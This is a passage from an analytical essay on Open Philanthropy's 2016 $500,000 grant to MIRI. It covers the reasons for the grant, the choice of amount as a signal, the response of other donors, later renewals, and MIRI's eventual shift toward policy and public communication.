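Open Philanthropy also argued from the same history that MIRI might have more good effects that would be hard to predict, since it had already had some. This argument relies on the weak premise that the abilities behind the early success were still at work in 2016. Most of the researchers had joined recently, as Open Philanthropy noted when it argued that they might improve. Solving an important problem mathematically also takes different abilities from recognising it.

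Soares argued in the forum discussion that the same unusual intuitions about formal questions that had led MIRI to the alignment problem early might keep producing insights as it worked on the problem's parts. Gregory objected that MIRI had heavily promoted its earlier work on decision theory, which then remained obscure. Soares had already pointed out that the work attracted a lot of interest from professional decision theorists at a conference in Cambridge the previous year, but that interest doesn't show that the work solved a problem. MIRI's history is good evidence that it could pick important subjects, but much weaker evidence about whether its mathematics would help.

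### Smaller reasons, and payment for MIRI's time

Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with helping other researchers and effective altruists, and with giving substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students. Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations itself, so MIRI's support for them counts in its favour only as far as one trusts those earlier decisions. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's values were close to its own, especially on effective altruism. Shared values matter for general support because the funder doesn't control how the recipient spends the money. But they also increase the risk of the "echo chamber" that Karnofsky had worried about.

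MIRI was also relatively shovel-ready, since it worked specifically on AI risk and had room for more funding. The term didn't fit this grant well, because the investigation had taken so much staff time, but it would fit a renewal better.

The last of the smaller reasons was to compensate MIRI, through a participation grant, for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants (2015)* (2017) explains that GiveWell made such grants because an evaluation takes a charity a good deal of effort and may not lead to a recommendation. The usual amount was $100,000. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants* reports that the foundation provided enough for five more grants in September 2016.

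Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had put several times as much capacity into the process as charities that GiveWell had paid a flat $100,000 for participating. At that rate, three times the effort would be worth $300,000 and five times would be worth the whole grant, though this is only a rough guide because GiveWell did not pay by the hour. Open Philanthropy said that participation was only part of its thinking and would not justify the full amount. Even so, payment for time could account for a large share of the $500,000, leaving less to justify on other grounds. Gregory called the emphasis on reasons unrelated to research "hardly a ringing endorsement", and Soares agreed that the write-up was not an endorsement.

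### MIRI's conduct and isolation

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff, without giving examples, and saw potential for more harm of this kind.

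These concerns weaken the first two reasons for the grant. Betting on research that will probably fail makes sense if the money is all that can be lost, but if MIRI was putting capable people off the subject, the loss could be greater. Anyone it drove away would also have to be subtracted from the researchers it brought in, and Open Philanthropy estimated neither number. Open Philanthropy planned to raise its concerns with MIRI's staff, and it listed the extra time this would take them among its reasons for the grant.

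Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's distance from universities and from machine learning, because it felt intuitively that safety research works best close to the most advanced systems. In the forum discussion, MIRI argued that distance from academia has advantages, since a nonprofit's researchers can take on work that is neither easy to publish nor profitable for a company. MIRI was not completely cut off, either. Its researchers and associates had co-written two papers for a leading AI conference that year, and an academic from outside the field reported that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities.

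### How well the grant fitted the strategy

Much of the case for the grant follows from the strategy of May 2016. Karnofsky wanted the field to grow, and until it did, he was prepared to support groups largely for their leadership and mission. That spring, Open Philanthropy had also described its "hits-based giving" approach, under which it would consider work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Dewey later estimated a 10% chance for MIRI's theory, which is almost exactly that level of risk.

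In other ways the grant fitted badly. Karnofsky had made AI risk a priority largely because transformative AI might arrive soon, but the advisors expected Agent Foundations to help least if deep learning produced it soon. Karnofsky also preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, and thought Open Philanthropy would build the field best by supporting people who were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

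The most serious conflict was over expert judgment. Karnofsky wanted technical people to make the technical judgments, and he had warned that encouraging a line of research without enough support from leading researchers could backfire by making people take all research on the risks less seriously. Open Philanthropy then asked such researchers about MIRI, received mostly unfavourable answers, and gave money partly because the answers might be wrong. A funder that reasons this way can easily give more weight to praise than to criticism. In 2017, one researcher's enthusiasm helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support, although most of its advisors still disagreed.

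The experts' criticism was the main reason Open Philanthropy did not give MIRI more in 2016. The advisors also agreed that MIRI should get something, but their reason was its early work on the value alignment problem, and most of the money would pay for research they had just judged unpromising.

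## Why the amount was $500,000, and how the judgment held up

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers and stopped treating fundraising as a priority. Soares had said he would spend no extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and the staff to run the organisation. MIRI would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open technical problems in AI safety, and it wanted $5 million for them.

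Open Philanthropy would probably have committed to the top figure of $1.5 million a year for two years, or $3 million. The $500,000 it gave was a sixth of that total and about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million. If $1.5 million a year would pay for four to six researchers, $500,000 would pay for one or two. MIRI also had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so the smaller grant limited how fast it could grow but did not endanger its existing work.

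### The amount as a signal

Open Philanthropy had difficulty choosing a figure and settled on the one it thought would "most accurately signal our attitude". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet its full needs. The sum was similar to what it expected to give higher-end academics in the field, though not the very highest. The figure also included credit for MIRI's other contributions, so Open Philanthropy was not rating MIRI's research as highly as theirs.

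In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave a further reason that the 2016 write-up had left out. It had not yet made many AI grants in 2016, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. This is believable given the size of its AI grants that year, which its review of 2016 put at about $11 million. MIRI received less than 5% of that, but a $3 million commitment would have made it the second-largest recipient. An AI researcher who saw only the list of grants could then easily have concluded that Open Philanthropy considered MIRI's approach one of the best available.

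Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2016 was for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell was setting up at UC Berkeley. Its main argument, in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), was that a well-funded academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). A smaller grant paid a nonprofit to assist Russell's centre (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2017). Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Life Institute twice.

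| Recipient | Award | Total | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | Research proposals from an open call |
| Future of Life Institute | 2016 | $100,000 | General support for the coming year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years, to launch the centre |
| **MIRI** | August 2016 | $500,000 | One year, general support |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2016 | about $2,400,000 | University research group |
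| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Three years, general support |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | July 2017 | $403,890 | Core support and help for Russell's centre |
| **MIRI** | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years, general support |

It is hard to infer Open Philanthropy's opinion of each group from the size of its grant on this list. Russell's centre received about $1.1 million a year, but he estimated that it could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. So Open Philanthropy didn't meet all of his needs either, although it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks. The Future of Life Institute received a fifth of what MIRI did in 2016, even though its Puerto Rico conference had impressed Open Philanthropy. The institute had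 modest plans and could probably have raised most of the money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was worth $10 million a year, twenty times MIRI's. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended on a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both by then OpenAI researchers, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. They were two of the four advisors who had assessed MIRI, and they now worked for an organization whose grant was sixty times as large in total. This does not show that they judged MIRI unfairly, and Christiano had been the most favourable of the four.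 The difference in size mostly reflects what Open Philanthropy hoped to gain from a board seat at a leading lab, so it is a poor measure of whose safety research was better.

Using one number both to fund and to signal is a problem because the two purposes can call for different amounts. The right amount of funding depends on what the next dollar would achieve at MIRI compared with elsewhere, while the right signal depends on what the funder thinks of MIRI overall. Open Philanthropy had already given that opinion in a long public write-up. If another $1 million a year would have done more good at MIRI than elsewhere, withholding it meant losing that good to repeat an opinion already published.

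A better argument for starting small is that a one-year grant let Open Philanthropy learn more before deciding on a larger one. Soares understood that it was giving the money partly to see what MIRI achieved with it, and MIRI's reserves kept the harm from waiting fairly small. Open Philanthropy generally avoids providing more than half of a recipient's funding, so that the recipient does not become too dependent on it, but this limit would not have ruled out the full $1.5 million. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other sources in 2016, so the larger grant would have been 43–48% of its income. It would have stayed within the limit only if other donors kept giving.

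### Other donors and the autumn fundraiser

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) told supporters that its growth plans assumed they would give about as much as they had the previous year. Its fundraiser ran from 16 September to 31 October, with targets of $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million. Reaching the lowest target would let it carry out its plans with some caution (MIRI 2016). Donors had given about $589,000 by the deadline, nearly half of it in the final week, and reached the lowest target only in December.

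Gregory suspected that the write-up had discouraged donors and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had set no target for MIRI's total income. Donors might therefore have taken its criticism as an argument against growth and given less, leaving MIRI with about as much money as before. Soares had a related worry, that donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. Both concerns arise because a partial grant shows how much one funder will give, but other donors still have to guess whether that funder wants them to supply the rest.

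MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with a single one in autumn, and its best guess in *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. Its donor records supported this only weakly, and MIRI could not yet rule out a real decline.

The final accounts favour MIRI's explanation. By 11 November MIRI had received $1.23 million in 2016, not counting Open Philanthropy's grant. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it received $2.29 million over the whole year, or $1.79 million without the grant. So about $560,000 came in during the last seven weeks, almost as much as in the whole fundraiser, although some of it may have been pledged earlier. The $1.79 million was also within MIRI's forecast range and above its 2015 income of $1.58 million.

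But a single donor, Blake Borgeson, had given $300,000 of that shortly before the grant. Everyone else gave about $1.49 million, slightly less than the 2015 total. The grant does not seem to have displaced much other money, but these figures cannot show whether donors would have given more without it. Beckstead and Dewey also publicly recommended MIRI to individual donors that December, which should have reassured any who thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to stop giving.

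MIRI still said it could not afford to try out all the promising researchers it had found. But it hired at least five research staff in 2017, about as many as the full grant was supposed to add, though others left. It spent just under $2.1 million that year, less than the $2.25 million it had planned. The smaller grant may have slowed MIRI at first, but by the end of 2017 money was no longer its main constraint. It had raised $5.85 million that year, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency.

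### The early renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought it would very likely renew the grant after a year, and it planned a more thorough reassessment after two. To renew again at that point, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, other new benefits, or some combination of these.

In October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 rate and five-sixths of what Open Philanthropy had declined to give per year. Because the new grant ran for three years, its total was larger than the $3 million commitment Open Philanthropy had rejected.

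The main reason was the outside review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally give a lab this much based on such a review alone, but the review strengthened the case it had already made in 2016. Open Philanthropy and its advisors were still sceptical on balance, but it now had much more confidence that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

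Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had made several more AI grants since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less. This had nothing to do with MIRI's performance. Some of the difference between $500,000 and $1.25 million was therefore due to how many other organisations Open Philanthropy had funded, and a donor who read the 2016 figure as a grade for MIRI could not have known that.

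MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains how Open Philanthropy set the new figure. MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay half, provided MIRI could raise the rest. This was a better method than choosing a sum for its symbolism, because other donors could see what share Open Philanthropy would pay and how much was left for them to give.

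### How MIRI did against the conditions

The case for Agent Foundations became stronger but not easier to evaluate. The favourable review was good evidence that logical induction was impressive work, but its relevance to real AI systems remained in dispute. In early 2017 MIRI also began keeping more of its research private, because some results might speed up the development of general AI and because its researchers would otherwise have to weigh that danger each time they found something. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves a funder with less to examine. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support after MIRI had announced the policy.

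MIRI rated its progress on logical uncertainty and related problems 5 out of 5 for both 2015 and 2016, the period in which Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found relatively limited progress. MIRI based each rating on the largest result in that area, and by then it could take logical induction into account. The ratings show how much the two sides disagreed, but they do little to settle who was right, because MIRI was assessing its own work.

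The machine learning agenda failed the test. MIRI classified most of its work on the agenda as either making systems tolerant of errors or specifying what they should value. Soares had predicted "modest" progress on each in 2016, or 3 out of 5, but afterwards rated progress on the first at 1 and on the second at 2. For 2017 he predicted 1 for both. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that MIRI reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems seemed less tractable than its other work, and that the researchers working on it moved on to other projects. Their departure was the largest reason MIRI spent less than planned.

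This happened just as MIRI was becoming more convinced that the agenda's scenario might come true. In 2017 its senior staff concluded that general AI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, and was more likely than they had thought to resemble existing machine learning. Open Philanthropy had been right to doubt MIRI's advantage in this kind of work, and very few of its hopes for the new agenda were met.

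When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, it listed the same virtues it had seen in 2016 and no new kind of benefit. Strictly speaking, this broke no promise, since the conditions applied only to a decision two years after the first grant. But a three-year commitment made in 2017 removed most of the pressure to reassess in 2018.

### The grants of 2019 and 2020

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy supplemented the three-year grant with more general support, and an addition that November brought the new support to $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 it granted another $7,703,750 over two years. A committee for effective altruism support set both amounts by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy wrote of both grants that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had before, and it did not publish a new assessment of MIRI's research for either one.

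The 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) calculated that this was roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. By then Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about $14.6 million in general support, 29 times the first grant. It gave MIRI another $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk.

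If Open Philanthropy's opinion of the pros and cons had barely changed, something else must explain the increase, perhaps MIRI's larger budget or the committee's different way of deciding. Either could justify more money, but the larger grant no longer sent the careful signal of 2016, when Open Philanthropy limited its grant to a third of what MIRI could use so as not to imply too much approval. Four years later, it was paying for most of MIRI's work and gave only a few sentences of explanation.

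### What became of the research

Much of the later money supported a project that did not exist when the reviewers read MIRI's papers. In 2017 MIRI began mostly private research into new foundations for AI that people could align, avoiding the gradient-descent training that deep learning uses. Eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares wrote in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to remain their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because of the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

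This is evidence against the bet Open Philanthropy made from 2017 onwards, though a funder that accepts a 90% chance of failure should expect most of its bets to fail. It is weaker evidence about the 2016 reviews, because the failed project was not the logical uncertainty work that the reviewers had criticised. That work continued in public on a smaller scale. Vanessa Kosoy used ideas from logical induction to improve methods for predicting sequences unrelated to logic. The *Optimal Predictors* draft grew into a revised paper, with Alex Appel as co-author, which a journal published in 2020. The research could evidently produce respectable mathematics, but none of these results shows that it made an actual AI system safer, which was the advisors' main doubt.

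MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals for aligning AI, and MIRI did not conclude that its critics had found a better approach. The leaders expected whatever they tried next to look unlike the popular approaches.

In 2023 MIRI changed its main purpose. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and would explain its views to a wide audience, while continuing some research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its top priority. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was supporting only "a small amount" of technical alignment research of its own.

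In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's way of communicating put people off. MIRI has since made communication a central activity, with mixed early results. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. Journalists were often sharply divided over it. MIRI says it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

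MIRI is now much richer than it was in 2016. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, mostly on communication, policy work and operations. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who set up Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna. His gift was twenty times the 2016 grant. By then, MIRI had largely given up the research that Open Philanthropy had spent a long time trying to assess.
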